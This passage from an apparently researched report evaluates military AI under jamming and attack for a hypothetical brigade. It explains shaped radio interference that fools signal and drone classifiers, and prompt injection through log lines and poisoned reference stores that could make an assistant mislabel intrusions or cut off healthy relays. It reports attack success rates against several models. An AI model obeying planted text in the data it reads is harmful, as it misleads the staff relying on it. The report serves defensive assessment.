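| One of six receivers is silent | Labels signals from the other five | The uncovered area, shaded, with the time of the last data |
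| Enemy positions from division are 20 minutes old | Keeps them but widens the possible area | The age, and a circle around each position |
| Only 12 of 40 network devices have sent logs | Answers from those 12 | "Based on 12 of 40 devices" |
| The security software has isolated the classifier | Removes the old labels | "Classifier off. Use manual procedure" |

An empty screen can mean either that there are no jammers in the north or that nobody is listening for them there. The two are often confused, so staff need the first row to tell which is true.

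How long data stays useful depends on what it describes. Twenty minutes after it was last seen, a vehicle moving at 30 km/h could be anywhere within 10 km, an area of about 314 square kilometres. A radar on a concrete base will still be where it was. With one expiry time for all data, the software would either discard good information or keep dangerously outdated information, so the programme has to set a separate limit for each kind of data.

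In the third row, ordinary code should count the devices and add the line to the answer, because a language model may leave the line out or get the number wrong.

The fourth row has a precedent in recent NGC2 testing. Axios reported that monitoring tools detected unusual behaviour in one application and automatically quarantined it while investigators checked whether someone had compromised it. A command post with no link may be unable to reach investigators, so someone there needs the authority and training to restore the software or continue the work manually.

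DoD requires test organisations to support fielded systems that can raise automatic alerts, disengage, and return to earlier versions or safer modes. The organisations must also evaluate how well users can predict the system's behaviour outside its expected limits. A tester could check this by cutting off one receiver without warning, then asking the operator five minutes later which parts of the map to trust.

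### What the American exercises measured

At Ivy Mass the Army also used a small box that fits into the cable of a vehicle's communications system and imitates jamming without transmitting. According to Feeney (2026), in *Emulating the invisible threat*, it can reproduce the loss of low-orbit satellite and mobile-phone links. Testers could use it to put the invented server through the same outage before and after an update. It would not test the emission classifier, because the classifier's receivers would have no jamming to pick up.

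Feeney quotes a team leader who said that reports of overcoming interference rose from two or three in a typical exercise to hundreds at Ivy Mass. The soldiers plainly got far more practice, but they also faced far more interference. Nobody can calculate a success rate from the reports without knowing how many outages the soldiers failed to overcome.

Accounts differ on how well NGC2 performed in the next big test, Project Convergence Capstone 6, at Fort Irwin, California, in July 2026. Joseph Welch, who oversees the programme, said that nearly 9,000 soldiers took part in more than 2,000 fire missions, and AFCEA's *Army Establishes the Way Forward With NGC2 Ecosystem* (2026) reports that connectivity stayed strong under persistent attack. But soldiers described overheated hardware and "semi-frequent connectivity issues" to the reporter for DefenseScoop's *‘Ready, but not done’* (2026), and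 Axios reported that some temporarily lost access to parts of the platform. The division's commander, Major General Patrick Ellis, called NGC2 "functional but not optimized" in the U.S. Army's *Army leaders* (2026).

Both sides could be right, since a network can stay up overall while individual users lose the application they need. The useful figure would be the share of time each unit could use each application. None of these accounts gives that figure, although more than 100 assessors collected data at the exercise, according to *Simulated threat environment pushes the Army's NGC2 network to its limits* (Borgeson, 2026). Borgeson also reports that the Army was still developing its simulation of complex degraded networks and hoped to have a fuller model for the next experiment.

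The heat could make local hosting difficult. Some soldiers kept antennas working by covering them with T-shirts soaked in iced water, and a server full of graphics processors would need its own cooling. Support is another problem. DefenseScoop reported that the Army barred suppliers from the training area so that units would learn to manage without them. Turner complained of radios that soldiers can physically repair but cannot configure because a supplier holds the software key. The brigade could have the same problem with an AI model locked by its supplier.

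These exercises tested the network and its users much more than the models, though Ivy Sting 2, in November 2025, included AI that recognises targets. Ellis told Breaking Defense (2025) that the team had spent a week training it on old vehicles the division uses for target practice. That is reasonable for a first trial, but recognising a wreck on a familiar range is weak evidence that the AI could recognise a camouflaged tank elsewhere.

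### On-board AI in Ukraine's drones

A drone's radio link tends to fail close to the target, where the drone is often much nearer to a jammer than to its operator. If the operator is 10 km away and a jammer of equal power at the target is 500 m away, the interference reaches the drone 400 times as strong as the operator's signal. At 25 metres a second, the drone is still 20 seconds from the target.

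On-board AI is meant to cover the gap when communications are degraded or cut. *Jamming tvinger frem KI-droner i Ukraina* (Valle, 2026), an article in a Norwegian engineering magazine, reports that operators in Ukraine still fly the drones by hand, while neural networks recognise objects and steer the last stretch. *Без GPS і постійного зв’язку*, from the Ukrainian news agency УНН, likewise describes AI that helps drones and missiles navigate, find targets and correct their routes under electronic attack, but cannot yet fully replace the operator.

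These reports establish what the software is for. To judge how well it works, an assessor would need hit rates with and without the AI, under the same jamming and against similar targets. A manufacturer's demonstration results would not be enough, because the manufacturer chooses the targets and the weather conditions for the test.

Fibre-optic drones avoid jamming without AI because they trail a thin cable and have no radio signal to jam. The clearest published figure is their share of the drones that Ukraine's National Guard uses, which has risen from about a fifth to 70%, according to *20% to 70%* (Vivdych, 2026). This measures use, not success, and supply and price may have contributed to the rise. Still, it suggests that units under heavy jamming value a dependable link at least as much as a drone that can finish its mission without one.

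Other Ukrainian systems still depend on links that can fail. Euronews' *Ukraine improves jet-powered drone interception rates, but Starlink disruptions threaten progress* (2026) reported in October that outages threatened recent gains in air defence. According to Ansell, Ukrainian forces also produce more than 600 terabytes of data a day. That averages about 56 gigabits a second, so much of the analysis has to happen near the sensors even without jamming.

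The hypothetical brigade could copy the fibre-optic drones by running cables from its nearest receivers to the server. Jamming could not cut off those receivers, and they would not reveal their position by transmitting. But vehicles and shellfire break cables, and Ansell and Turner warned that space-based sensors can spot exposed ones, so soldiers would have to bury the cables every time the command post moved.

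## Judging models that read radio signals and sensors under interference

The staff of the hypothetical command post would soon notice a failed satellite link. A failing emission classifier is harder to spot, because it still labels every signal it receives, and a wrong label looks the same on the screen as a right one. Before the brigade relies on the classifier, an assessor needs to know how strong interference must be to change the labels, and whether anyone has measured that with real transmitters.

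### From samples to a label

A digital receiver records a pair of numbers, called I and Q, thousands or millions of times a second. Each pair gives the radio wave's strength and its phase, which is how far the wave is through its cycle. If I is 0.6 and Q is 0.8, the strength is √(0.6² + 0.8²) = 1 and the phase is 53 degrees. Radios send data by changing these values in a regular way, which is called modulation. One of the simplest schemes turns the phase by 180 degrees to switch between 0 and 1, so the next pair might be −0.6 and −0.8.

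Recognising the modulation is a common first step in working out what is transmitting. In *Adversarial Attacks on Deep-Learning Based Radio Signal Classification*, Sadeghi and Larsson (2018) studied a neural network that does this from 128 pairs of numbers. The first layers of such a network slide small filters along the numbers, and each filter produces a high value where it meets a particular local pattern, such as a sudden phase change. Later layers combine these values into a score for each of 11 modulations, and the one with the highest score becomes the label. A receiver that takes 20 million pairs a second collects the model's entire input in only 6.4 microseconds.

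Some models first turn the samples into a spectrogram, a picture of the signal's strength at each frequency and moment, and search it much like a photograph. Others look for small manufacturing flaws that distinguish one transmitter from another of the same make. The brigade's invented classifier could work in any of these ways, and the choice affects how an enemy could fool it.

### Noise, unfamiliar conditions and shaped signals

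Engineers compare signal powers in decibels (dB). A difference of 10 dB is a factor of 10 in power, and 20 dB is a factor of 100, so interference 10 dB below a signal has one-tenth of its power.

| Cause of failure | Effect on the labels | Evidence to ask for |
|---|---|---|
| Noise | More errors as the signal gets weaker | Accuracy at each ratio of signal to noise |
| Unfamiliar conditions | Errors cluster by place, receiver or type of emitter | Results from places and receivers absent from the training data |
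| Shaped interference | Labels change although the signal still looks clean | Results against attacks tuned to this model, at a stated power |

Noise and crude jamming both blur the I and Q values until one pattern looks like another. A single accuracy figure doesn't show how much interference it takes for a classifier to start failing. For example, *CNN-LSTM Hybrid Architecture for Over-the-Air Automatic Modulation Classification Using SDR* (Padhya, Acharya and colleagues, 2025) reports 93.48% accuracy for a classifier that also identified live signals from a custom-built FM transmitter. Such a figure depends on the mix of signals in the test. Suppose a classifier gets 95% of strong signals right but can only guess among 11 labels for faint ones, getting about 9% right. It scores 86% on a test set with nine strong signals for every faint one, and 52% on an even mix.

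A classifier can fail in unfamiliar conditions even when the signal is strong. *CSI Simulation* (2026) cites work in which signal classifiers trained on synthetic data lost significant accuracy unless the training allowed for the radio channel, meaning everything that happens to a signal between the transmitting and receiving antennas. It also cites an example from the related task of locating a radio, in which models had an error of 25 metres on synthetic data and 184 metres on real measurements. A supplier's simulated results are therefore weak evidence of how a model will perform in real terrain, even with no enemy present.

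The third problem, shaped interference, is the designed disturbance from the first section, sent by radio.

### The first experiments

Sadeghi and Larsson used computer-generated signals to test how interference affects a neural network that labels radio signals. When the attacker knew both the model and the exact signal, interference no stronger than the background noise made the network mislabel every signal at all three noise levels tested.

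An attacker in the field can't know the exact signal in advance, so Sadeghi and Larsson also built a single pattern for use against any signal. At a power 10 dB below the signal's, it halved the network's accuracy. Random noise of the same power did much less damage. A pattern designed on a different network worked about as well, and shifting it in time barely weakened it.

These results were alarming, but the experiment left out the radio path. The researchers added the pattern directly to the model's input, as if the attacker had a cable into the receiver.

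In *Channel-Aware Adversarial Attacks Against Deep Learning-Based Wireless Signal Classifiers*, Kim, Sagduyu and colleagues (2020) simulated the radio channel between the attacker and the receiver. At low power, an attack designed without regard to the channel had little effect. An attack designed for one receiver's channel worked against that receiver but did not affect a second receiver with a different channel. Knowing the channel helped the attacker more than knowing the exact signal.

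That result was good for defenders, but the researchers also designed a single pattern for both channels together, and it fooled both receivers. They assumed throughout that the interference was synchronized with the signal, which favors the attacker.

### Why shaped interference weakens over the air

The channel can weaken or reverse the effect of a designed disturbance by changing its phase. In the first section, such a disturbance lowered a jammer's score from 0.8 to −0.2, and the simple classifier labeled it "friendly". If the 2,000 numbers are treated as 1,000 I and Q pairs, and the disturbance arrives at the intended strength but with its phase turned by an angle φ, it lowers the score by cos φ instead of 1.0. At 90 degrees it has no effect on the score, and at 180 degrees it makes the signal look even more like a jammer. The label changes only if cos φ is above 0.8, which is true of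 about one phase in five.

An attacker is unlikely to be able to control that angle from a distance. At 2.45 GHz, a frequency that many drones use, lengthening the interference's path by three centimetres shifts its phase by 90 degrees. The phase also drifts because the two radios' clocks differ slightly. In its over-the-air tests, *Replicating the Signature* (2026) measured a frequency shift of about 870 hertz, which rotates the phase through a full circle roughly every millisecond. The researchers also ran the attack with a correction for the distortions they had measured, and a patient enemy with similar equipment could try the same.

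Timing is a further obstacle for attackers. *Adversarial Attacks Against Deep Learning-Based Radio Frequency Fingerprint Identification* (Ma, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) examined models that identify individual transmitters. In its real-time attack, the attacker must hear the start of a message before adding interference to the rest. This attack worked less well than interference covering the whole message, but better than interference sent with no attempt at timing. These results differ from the 2018 finding that shifts in time hardly matter, so the importance of timing probably depends on the signal and the model.

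The attacker may also have assumed the wrong radio environment. *Collusion-Driven Impersonation Attack on Channel-Resistant RF Fingerprinting* (2025) found that attempts to imitate another transmitter became less successful as the real channel differed more from the one the attacker had assumed.

More power can make up for some of this, but it makes the interference easier to notice. *Zero-Knowledge Remote Adversarial Attack against Wi-Fi-based Human Activity Recognition for Privacy Protection* (2026) studied interference with models that use Wi-Fi signals to sense people's movements. Above certain power levels, the interference disrupted the Wi-Fi link itself.

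However, most of these obstacles apply only when the interference and the signal come from different transmitters. An enemy emitter can also alter its own signal. *Dual-Domain Constraints* (2025) tested this in simulation, with a sender that changes its transmission slightly so that an eavesdropper's classifier gets the modulation wrong. The change and the signal leave the same antenna, take the same path and arrive in step. The sender's main limit is that the altered signal still has to do its job, whether carrying a message or jamming a relay. The attack path in the invented command post's risk assessment works this way, with a jammer whose own waveform looks friendly, so the programme can't count on the channel to protect the classifier.

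### Trials with real signals

Ma and colleagues recorded real signals from small commercial radios in an office, two metres from the receiver. They then used a computer to add interference directly to the processed input. Interference designed with full knowledge of the model cut accuracy from 97.6% to 5.2%, even at 30 dB below the signal, or one-thousandth of its power. Random noise of the same power had hardly any effect.

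Another test used a more realistic attacker, who had different radios and a different model and had to wait for each message to start. With interference 18 dB below the signal, this attacker made the model under test misidentify 81.7% of messages.

Forcing one particular wrong answer took more power than causing any wrong answer. When Ma and colleagues tried to make every message appear to come from one chosen radio, they succeeded with 21.3% of messages when the attack was 30 dB weaker than the signal and 71.6% when it was 25 dB weaker. A jammer's operator who wants the label "friendly radio" therefore has a harder task than one who will accept any label except "jammer". But the brigade would lose track of the jammer in both cases, so a test should count both kinds of error.

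In *Real-World Adversarial Attacks on RF-Based Drone Detectors*, Gazit, Itzhakev and colleagues (2025) transmitted interference over the air to attack five models that search spectrograms for the radio signals of four types of drone. They designed a pattern to hide one type, the Mavic 2 Zoom, and played it in a loop from a separate transmitter, with the drone 3, 5 or 7 metres from the receiving antenna. The pattern arrived about 10 dB below the drone's signal.

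The pattern raised the share of the drone's signals that the models missed from under 10% to between 71.5% and 100%, depending on the model and the distance. The models still missed at most 18.3% of the other drones' signals, so an operator would see those drones appear as usual and have no reason to suspect the detector.

This attack still worked when transmitted over the air. One likely reason is that these detectors use the signal's strength at each frequency and discard its phase, which the channel distorts most easily. The researchers had also designed the pattern to work regardless of its timing.

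The results may not apply to other settings, drones or attackers. The trial took place in one office, with idle drones that stayed on a fixed channel, and the published over-the-air results cover only one drone type. In the digital tests, two of the five models still detected another type, the Mavic Pro, with scores of 0.90 and 0.92 out of 1. The attackers also knew which kinds of model they faced and had recordings from the same drones.

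The short distances are a less serious limitation than they seem, because if a drone carried both transmitters, the two signals would weaken by the same proportion in open space, so their ratio would be the same at 7 kilometres as at 7 metres. Movement, echoes and background noise could still spoil the attack at long range, and nobody seems to have published a trial that would settle whether they do.

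The hypothetical brigade's operating envelope specified full performance with interference up to one-tenth of the signal's power, or 10 dB below the signal. In the digital tests by Gazit and colleagues, random noise at that level made almost no difference, so detectors like theirs could meet the requirement against a crude jammer, but they would have failed it almost completely against the shaped pattern. The requirement needs separate limits for random and shaped interference.

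### Cameras and radars

Camera models have the same weakness, but the attacker has to put something in the camera's view. Matt Turek of the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), the US military's research agency, described a sticker that could make a model miss an object or mistake a tank for a school bus, according to DefenseScoop's *DARPA transitions new technology to shield military AI systems from trickery* (2024).

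Such stickers work less well at a distance. A camera with 1,920 pixels across a 10-degree view covers a width of about 175 metres at a range of one kilometre, which gives 11 pixels per metre. A half-metre sticker is then five or six pixels wide, too few to show a detailed pattern. At 100 metres it is 55 pixels wide and poses a more serious danger. Light, mud and viewing angle also change what the camera records. An assessor should therefore ask at what range and from which angles the supplier tested.

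A radar model labels echoes of the radar's own pulses. An enemy can change the echoes with metal reflectors, or receive a pulse and send back a false echo. The pulse's arrival helps the enemy time the false echo. Bastian (2025), in *Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER)*, a DARPA briefing, complained that most academic work on fooling AI ignores physically possible attacks and the full chain from sensor to decision. Results from editing image files or recorded echoes are therefore only a first step in judging a model.

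### Retraining, rejecting and cross-checking

In adversarial training, engineers attack their own model, add the misleading signals to the training data with the correct labels, train again, and repeat. This usually helps against attacks like those in the training data. Kim and colleagues avoided it because it requires the defender to know what kind of attack to expect. *Adapt under Attack and Domain Shift* (2025) proposes training a signal classifier for attacks and unfamiliar conditions together, which is closer to what a brigade would face. Whatever the method, testers should tune fresh attacks to the retrained model, because it has learned to resist the old ones.

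An input check examines the signal and withholds the label if something looks wrong. *Countermeasures Against Adversarial Examples in Radio Signal Classification* (2024) combined a rejection system with noise added during training, and found the combination more accurate on misleading signals than an unprotected network. *A Neural Rejection System Against Universal Adversarial Perturbations in Radio Signal Classification* (2025) applies rejection to patterns that can mislead the classifier when added to any signal. *A JiT-Based Denoising Defense Method Against Adversarial Examples* (2026) instead cleans the signal before classifying it. An enemy who captures the server also gets the check or the cleaner, and can design signals to get past it.

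Rejecting signals also causes problems on days without an attack. The invented classifier examines a million signal segments a day, so a check that wrongly rejects 1% of them produces 10,000 "unknown" labels, of which the staff can review only 40. The software would have to group the rejected segments by place and frequency. The assessor should ask for the false-rejection rate along with the share of attacks caught.

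Using several receivers can make misclassification less likely to go unnoticed, but the benefit depends on whether the receivers fail independently. Suppose a shaped signal fools the classifier 30% of the time at each of three receivers, and the software raises an alert if any of them labels the signal hostile. If the failures are independent, the signal escapes only 0.3³ = 2.7% of the time, although false alarms may nearly triple. Interference from a separate transmitter reaches each receiver through a different channel, which helps the defender. However, an emitter that shapes its own signal sends the same misleading waveform to all three receivers, so they may fail together and the escape rate could be close to 30%.

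Direction-finding is a better cross-check, because changing the waveform doesn't change where the signal comes from. A strong "friendly" signal from a hillside where the brigade has no radios is worth investigating, whatever the classifier's score. Pairing a camera with a thermal sensor or a laser scanner helps for the same reason, because a painted pattern that fools the camera may be invisible to the other sensor. Attackers can adapt to this too, and DARPA's *Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER) Frequently Asked Questions (FAQ)* (2025) tells prospective attack teams to consider effects on multiple sensors.

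### A guarantee from added noise

Tests of all these defences can show that known attacks fail, but a better attack may appear later. Randomised smoothing offers a mathematical guarantee against every attack up to a certain size. In *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019) proved the tightest version of this guarantee for random noise with a normal (bell-shaped) distribution.

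The method is simple. The software makes many copies of the received signal and adds different random noise to each. It then asks the classifier to label every copy and reports the most common label. Let *σ* be the standard deviation of the noise, *p*₁ the probability that a noisy copy gets the top label, and *p*₂ the probability that it gets the runner-up. The reported label cannot change as long as the size of the interference is below

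*R* = (*σ* / 2) × (Φ⁻¹(*p*₁) − Φ⁻¹(*p*₂))

Here "size" means the square root of the sum of the squared changes to all the numbers in the signal. Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the standard normal cumulative distribution function, so Φ⁻¹(0.9) is about 1.28 because 90% of a bell curve lies below the point 1.28 standard deviations above its average.

The guarantee holds because interference shifts the whole cloud of noisy copies. If the shift is small compared with the width of the cloud, the old and new clouds mostly overlap, so the top label can lose only a limited share of the copies. In the worst case, a flat boundary separates the two labels and the attacker pushes straight at it. With only two labels, a top share of 0.9 puts that boundary 1.28*σ* from the centre of the cloud, so the attacker has to push that far before the top label loses its majority.

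Now take a signal of 256 numbers with an average power of 1, noise with *σ* = 0.25, a top-label probability of 0.9, and 0.1 for all the other labels together. Then

*R* = 0.125 × (1.28 + 1.28) ≈ 0.32

The energy of the signal is 256 × 1 = 256. The guarantee covers interference with an energy of up to 0.32², or about 0.10. That is roughly 1/2,500 of the signal's energy, or 34 dB below the signal.

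That is very little power. In open space, a jammer as powerful as the emitter would have to be 50 times as far from the receiver as the emitter for its signal to arrive that weak. The pattern that hid the drone in the office had about 250 times as much power relative to the signal.

Adding more noise gives a bigger guarantee but makes the signal harder to classify. In the example, the added noise is 12 dB below the signal. To guarantee the label against interference 10 dB below the signal, *R* would have to be about 5.1. With *σ* = 2, the classifier would have to give the top label to 99.4% of the noisy copies, even though their noise would be four times as powerful as the signal. A longer recording would make that easier by giving the classifier more data, but the same *R* would then be a smaller fraction of the signal's energy. *An Overview and Prospective Outlook on Robust Training and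 Certification* (2022) cites several studies that find this conflict between accuracy and robustness is inherent in the method.

Kim and colleagues tested smoothing on their signal classifier, using 20 noisy copies of each signal. In one case, where the attacker had disguised one modulation as another, the classifier labelled 14 copies correctly and 6 incorrectly. That margin was too small for 95% confidence, so the classifier gave no answer. In another case it labelled all 20 copies correctly, and the defence succeeded. Training with a little added noise improved ordinary accuracy, but a lot of noise reduced it.

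Twenty copies is a small sample for estimating a probability, and classifying more copies takes more time. *Treatment of Statistical Estimation Problems in Randomized Smoothing for Adversarial Robustness* (2024) calls this the method's main weakness. At 1,000 copies per segment, the brigade's million segments a day would require a billion classifications, or about 11,600 a second. The server could apply smoothing only to signals that matter, such as strong new emitters labeled "friendly".

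### What the proof says about a jammer

Within its limit, the guarantee is stronger than any test result because it covers every shape of added interference, including shapes nobody has thought of. It holds even if the enemy has a copy of the model and perfect timing. It also applies to interference already in a received signal. If the signal has a guaranteed size of 0.32, any interference in it smaller than 0.32 did not change the label.

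But a guaranteed label can still be wrong. A classifier that was not trained on a new enemy radar may label it a phone mast in 99% of the noisy copies, and the proof will then guarantee "phone mast". The proof also doesn't cover interference above the limit, and a jammer a few kilometres away will usually exceed it. Finally, the proof assumes that interference only adds to the signal. A powerful jammer can overload the receiver and distort everything it records, and a receiver that automatically lowers its gain will weaken the wanted signal too.

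Each guarantee applies to one signal, so nobody can calculate it before the brigade receives that signal. A supplier can instead report the share of test recordings that the classifier labels correctly with a guarantee of at least a given size. Cohen and colleagues did this for ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, and reached 49% for changes smaller than 0.5. A change of 0.5 is equivalent to changing one colour value of one pixel by half its range, so such guarantees were modest even for a leading method.

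An assessor can use the figure to compare two classifiers, or to rule out one that tiny disturbances can cause to misclassify signals. The supplier should state it in decibels below the signal, because without a number the assessor can't tell how strong a disturbance "certified robust" covers. For interference at one-tenth of the signal's power, the brigade still depends on attack trials and on checks such as the direction a signal comes from.

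### DARPA's GARD and SABER programmes

DARPA set up Guaranteeing AI Robustness Against Deception (GARD) because existing defences tended to work only against particular attacks. DARPA's *GARD* describes the programme's aims as a theory of why models are vulnerable and defences that work against broad categories of attack. The programme was due to end in fiscal 2024, the last year for which the Pentagon requested funding ($10 million). DefenseScoop reported that some of the programme's tools had gone to the Chief Digital and AI Office.

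Several of GARD's products are publicly available. Armory is a testbed for running defences against known attacks in repeatable scenarios. The Adversarial Robustness Toolbox is a software library for attacking and defending models. According to DARPA (2021), it began outside GARD, which then worked on making it a standard tool. The other products include training materials with deliberately typical defences to practise on, and APRICOT, a dataset for studying printed patches that fool object detectors. The invented programme's engineers could use the toolbox to attack their own classifier, but they would have to supply the radio recordings and a channel model, since APRICOT is for cameras.

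Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER) is meant to build a red team, a group that plays the enemy, and have it attack complete systems in the field with a mixture of physical tricks, misleading inputs, hacking and electronic warfare. DARPA's *Sharpening AI warfighting advantage on the battlefield* (2025) explains that laboratory results may not carry over to real operations, because most demonstrations gave researchers complete control over the data and access to the model's inner workings.

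The plan Bastian presented in March 2025 has two exercises over 24 months. In the first, the red team tries to slow down a self-driving ground vehicle that may use cameras, thermal sensors, satellite navigation, laser scanners and radar. In the second, it tries to make an autonomous drone fail its reconnaissance or strike missions. The attacks have to affect the AI, so jamming that only cuts a link is out of scope.

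Bastian scores the red team on three normalised values: the share of performance the system keeps under attack, the time the attack takes, and its cost. The score is 1 divided by their weighted average, and the goal is to raise it by 40% during each exercise. Suppose an attack cuts a vehicle's average speed from 20 km/h to 8, so that it keeps 0.4 of its performance, and that time and cost are both 0.5. With equal weights, the score is 1 / 0.467, or 2.14. If the team then cuts the cost to 0.1, the score rises to 3.0, which meets the 40% goal even though the attack slows the vehicle no more than before. Cheap attacks are a concern, but an official deciding whether to field the vehicle should ask for its speeds with and without the attack.

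DARPA has published SABER's design, but there seem to be no public results yet, and the contracts are recent. Military & Aerospace Electronics' *BAE Systems to help defend military artificial intelligence (AI) from data poisoning* (2026) reported a $3.9 million award in February, and in May Kitware (2026), a software company, announced a two-year, $4 million award that includes field tests. DARPA's *SABER* still describes the operational security risks of battlefield AI as "largely unknown". Neither of the planned exercises includes a model that labels radio emissions, so the hypothetical brigade's programme would need its own trials even if SABER finishes on time.

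## Judging language models and agents that read hostile text

An enemy needs a transmitter and some knowledge of radio to fool the hypothetical brigade's emission classifier. The log-reading assistant may be easier to reach, because many network devices record the usernames typed in failed logins. Anyone who can get to the login prompt can therefore put a sentence into the logs without breaking in. Device names, web requests and error messages can also carry an attacker's text. An assistant that summarises radio messages or captured documents is even more exposed, since the enemy may have written every word it reads.

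### Instructions and data in one stream

A language model receives a single sequence of text, which for the invented assistant contains the developer's standing instructions, a soldier's question and hundreds of log lines. A well-written database program keeps commands separate from data, so text entered as a customer's name can't run as a command to delete a table. A language model has no such separation. It has only learned in training to follow some parts of the text and treat the rest as data, and this sometimes fails.

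In a prompt injection attack, a model follows hostile text as an instruction. The attack is indirect when the attacker places that text in a log line, email or web page, and direct when a user types it.

The damage from planted text depends on what the software can do. If the assistant only answers questions, planted text can make it give a false answer. An agent is a language model that can also call tools, which are programs that carry out actions such as sending a message or changing a setting. If the signal staff let the assistant isolate suspicious devices, planted text could make it cut off a healthy relay. The enemy would then have disrupted communications as a jammer does, but without transmitting.

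### Poisoned reference stores and floods of junk

Many assistants also look up documents before answering. Suppose the brigade's assistant searches a store of 10,000 manuals and incident reports, and for each question the software adds the five best matches to what the model reads. An attacker who slips in one document that closely matches a predictable question has changed 0.01% of the store but supplied one of the five documents the model reads for that answer.

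A document can mislead a model without containing an instruction. A false maintenance note saying that a certain relay always produces failed logins after a restart would be enough, and a filter that looks for instructions would not catch it.

Poisoned reference documents are easier to repair than poisoned training data, because staff can delete a bad document once they find it. The store should accept only signed documents from named authors, and each answer should list the documents it draws on, so that staff are likely to find a poisoned one. The assistant's answers should stay out of the store until a person has reviewed them. Otherwise, one planted log line could lead the assistant to write a false incident report and then draw on it for months.

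An intruder can also flood the logs with junk, which makes the assistant less likely to read the real evidence. Suppose the assistant can read only 1,000 of an hour's 5,000 log lines and picks them at random, and five of the 5,000 show an intrusion. The chance that it reads at least one of the five is 1 − 0.8⁵, or about 67%. If the intruder makes one device produce 45,000 extra lines, the chance drops to 1 − 0.98⁵, or about 10%.

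A quota for each device fixes most of this. With a limit of 25 lines from each of 40 devices, a flood from one device displaces only that device's lines. The people who monitor the assistant can check only about 40 alerts a day, so ordinary code should also count the lines and raise a single alert when a device's output jumps, rather than a separate alert for every odd line.

### Attack rates in 2025 and 2026

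Early tests of prompt injection used a fixed list of attack texts, and defences soon did well on them. In *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025), Nasr, Carlini and colleagues attacked twelve published defences with texts adapted to each one. The published attack success rates were near zero for most of the defences, but the adapted attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the twelve.

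Both models and attackers have improved since then. Kurakin, Karande and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms*, tested seven models in 100 synthetic scenarios. Each scenario gave the model an ordinary job, such as booking a tutoring session, and included some tools unrelated to that job. The attacker could add text to the result of the last tool call, and succeeded if the model then called one particular unrelated tool with the right details. The attacker was a group of 16 AI agents in teams of two, which shared notes and their best attempts and had up to 320 tries at each scenario.

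Google's Gemini 4 Argon resisted the attack best, but the attack still succeeded in 13% of scenarios within 150 tries and in 34% within 320. Against three models whose weights anyone can download (Kimi K3, GLM-5.3 and DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash), it succeeded in 99% of scenarios. This is a concern for the invented brigade, whose assistant has to run on a local server and is derived from an open model.

Those figures came from tests with the strongest attacker, which was Gemini 4 Argon itself. When the weaker Gemini 3.8 Flash attacked Gemini 4 Argon, its success rate within 150 tries was 1% or less. A programme that tested only with the weaker attacker would have recorded a nearly perfect score.

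Two choices in the experiment raised the attack success rates. The attacker's goals were harmless, so a model's refusal to do damage did not protect it. This seems a fair test for a command post, where the harmful action might be marking an alert as resolved. Kurakin and colleagues also switched off the defences that Google runs outside the Gemini models. In a side experiment, they left those defences on, used a weaker attacker with 25 tries, and took 80 scenarios from AgentDojo, an older benchmark. The attack succeeded against Gemini 3.6 Flash in 6 of the 80 scenarios (7.5%), compared with 99% of scenarios in the main experiment.

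Suppliers publish their own results in system cards, which are reports on a model's tests and risks. Anthropic's September 2026 card for Claude Fable 5.1 contains two results that look hard to reconcile. In the first test, which used a fixed set of 1,804 attacks that the security firm Gray Swan selected from public competitions, an attacker with 15 attempts had a 1.0% chance of success. In the second, Gray Swan ran an attacking program on 40 coding scenarios, after training it on the same scenarios against earlier Claude models. With 200 attempts at each scenario, the program succeeded at least once in 31 of them.

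The two tests also rank models in opposite orders. Claude Opus 5 did worse than Fable 5.1 on the fixed test, at 4.8% after 15 attempts, but better against the trained attacker, which broke 27 scenarios. The Decoder had earlier reported 2.0% for Opus 5 on Gray Swan's fixed test, before the test gained hundreds of new attacks and its set-up changed.

An agent's vulnerability also depends on the kind of software it controls. VentureBeat reports that none of 200 attacks on Claude Opus 4.6 succeeded in a restricted coding environment, but 17.8% of single attempts succeeded on a graphical desktop. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* reports a similar contrast for GPT-5.6 Sol, which failed against about 0.05% of direct attacks and 3.77% of indirect ones. The indirect rate is the relevant one for an assistant that reads logs.

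| Model | Setting | Attempts | Attack success | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Graphical desktop, no added safeguards | 1 | 17.8% | VentureBeat |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | The same | 200 | 78.6% | VentureBeat |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | OpenAI's indirect tests | Average per attempt | 3.77% | TechRepublic |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | Fixed attacks on coding, tools and desktop | 15 | 1.0% | Anthropic |
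| Claude Fable 5.1 | Coding, trained attacker, no added detectors | 200 per scenario | 31 of 40 scenarios | Anthropic |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | The same, with detectors | 200 per scenario | 18 of 40 scenarios | Anthropic |
| Gemini 4 Argon | Tool use, adaptive attacker, outer defences off | 320 per scenario | 34% of scenarios | Kurakin and colleagues |
| Three open-weight models | Tool use, adaptive attacker | 320 per scenario | 99% of scenarios | Kurakin and colleagues |

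### Why the number of attempts matters

If every attempt had the same independent chance *p* of working, the chance of at least one success in *k* attempts would be

1 − (1 − *p*)ᵏ

If *p* were 17.8% in every scenario, an attacker would be practically certain to succeed within 200 attempts. The measured success rate against Opus 4.6 was 78.6%, so some scenarios must have been much harder to break than others. The coding results for Fable 5.1 show the same pattern. The attacker succeeded in 9.26% of all attempts, enough to break all 40 scenarios if the successes had been spread evenly, but failed to break nine of them.

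An assessor should ask for the share of scenarios in which at least one attack succeeded, as well as the share of all attempts that succeeded, because an enemy who has found a weak scenario will keep using it. Anthropic's detectors for injected instructions reduced the success rate of attempts by 78%, from 9.26% to 2.05%, but reduced the number of scenarios with a successful attack by only 42%.

At the command post, an intruder who causes one failed login a minute gets 1,440 attempts a day. This overstates the danger in one respect, because the attackers in these tests learned whether each attempt had worked, and an outsider typing usernames usually wouldn't. But an enemy with a captured server could practise on it first and then send only the text that worked best.

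These tests mostly count unwanted actions, so they don't measure the attack in the invented risk assessment, in which the assistant tells the signal staff that a run of failed logins is routine maintenance. The programme can measure that attack by giving the assistant pairs of logs that are identical except that one contains the planted text, and counting how often the answer changes from "investigate" to "routine".

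### Filtering and training

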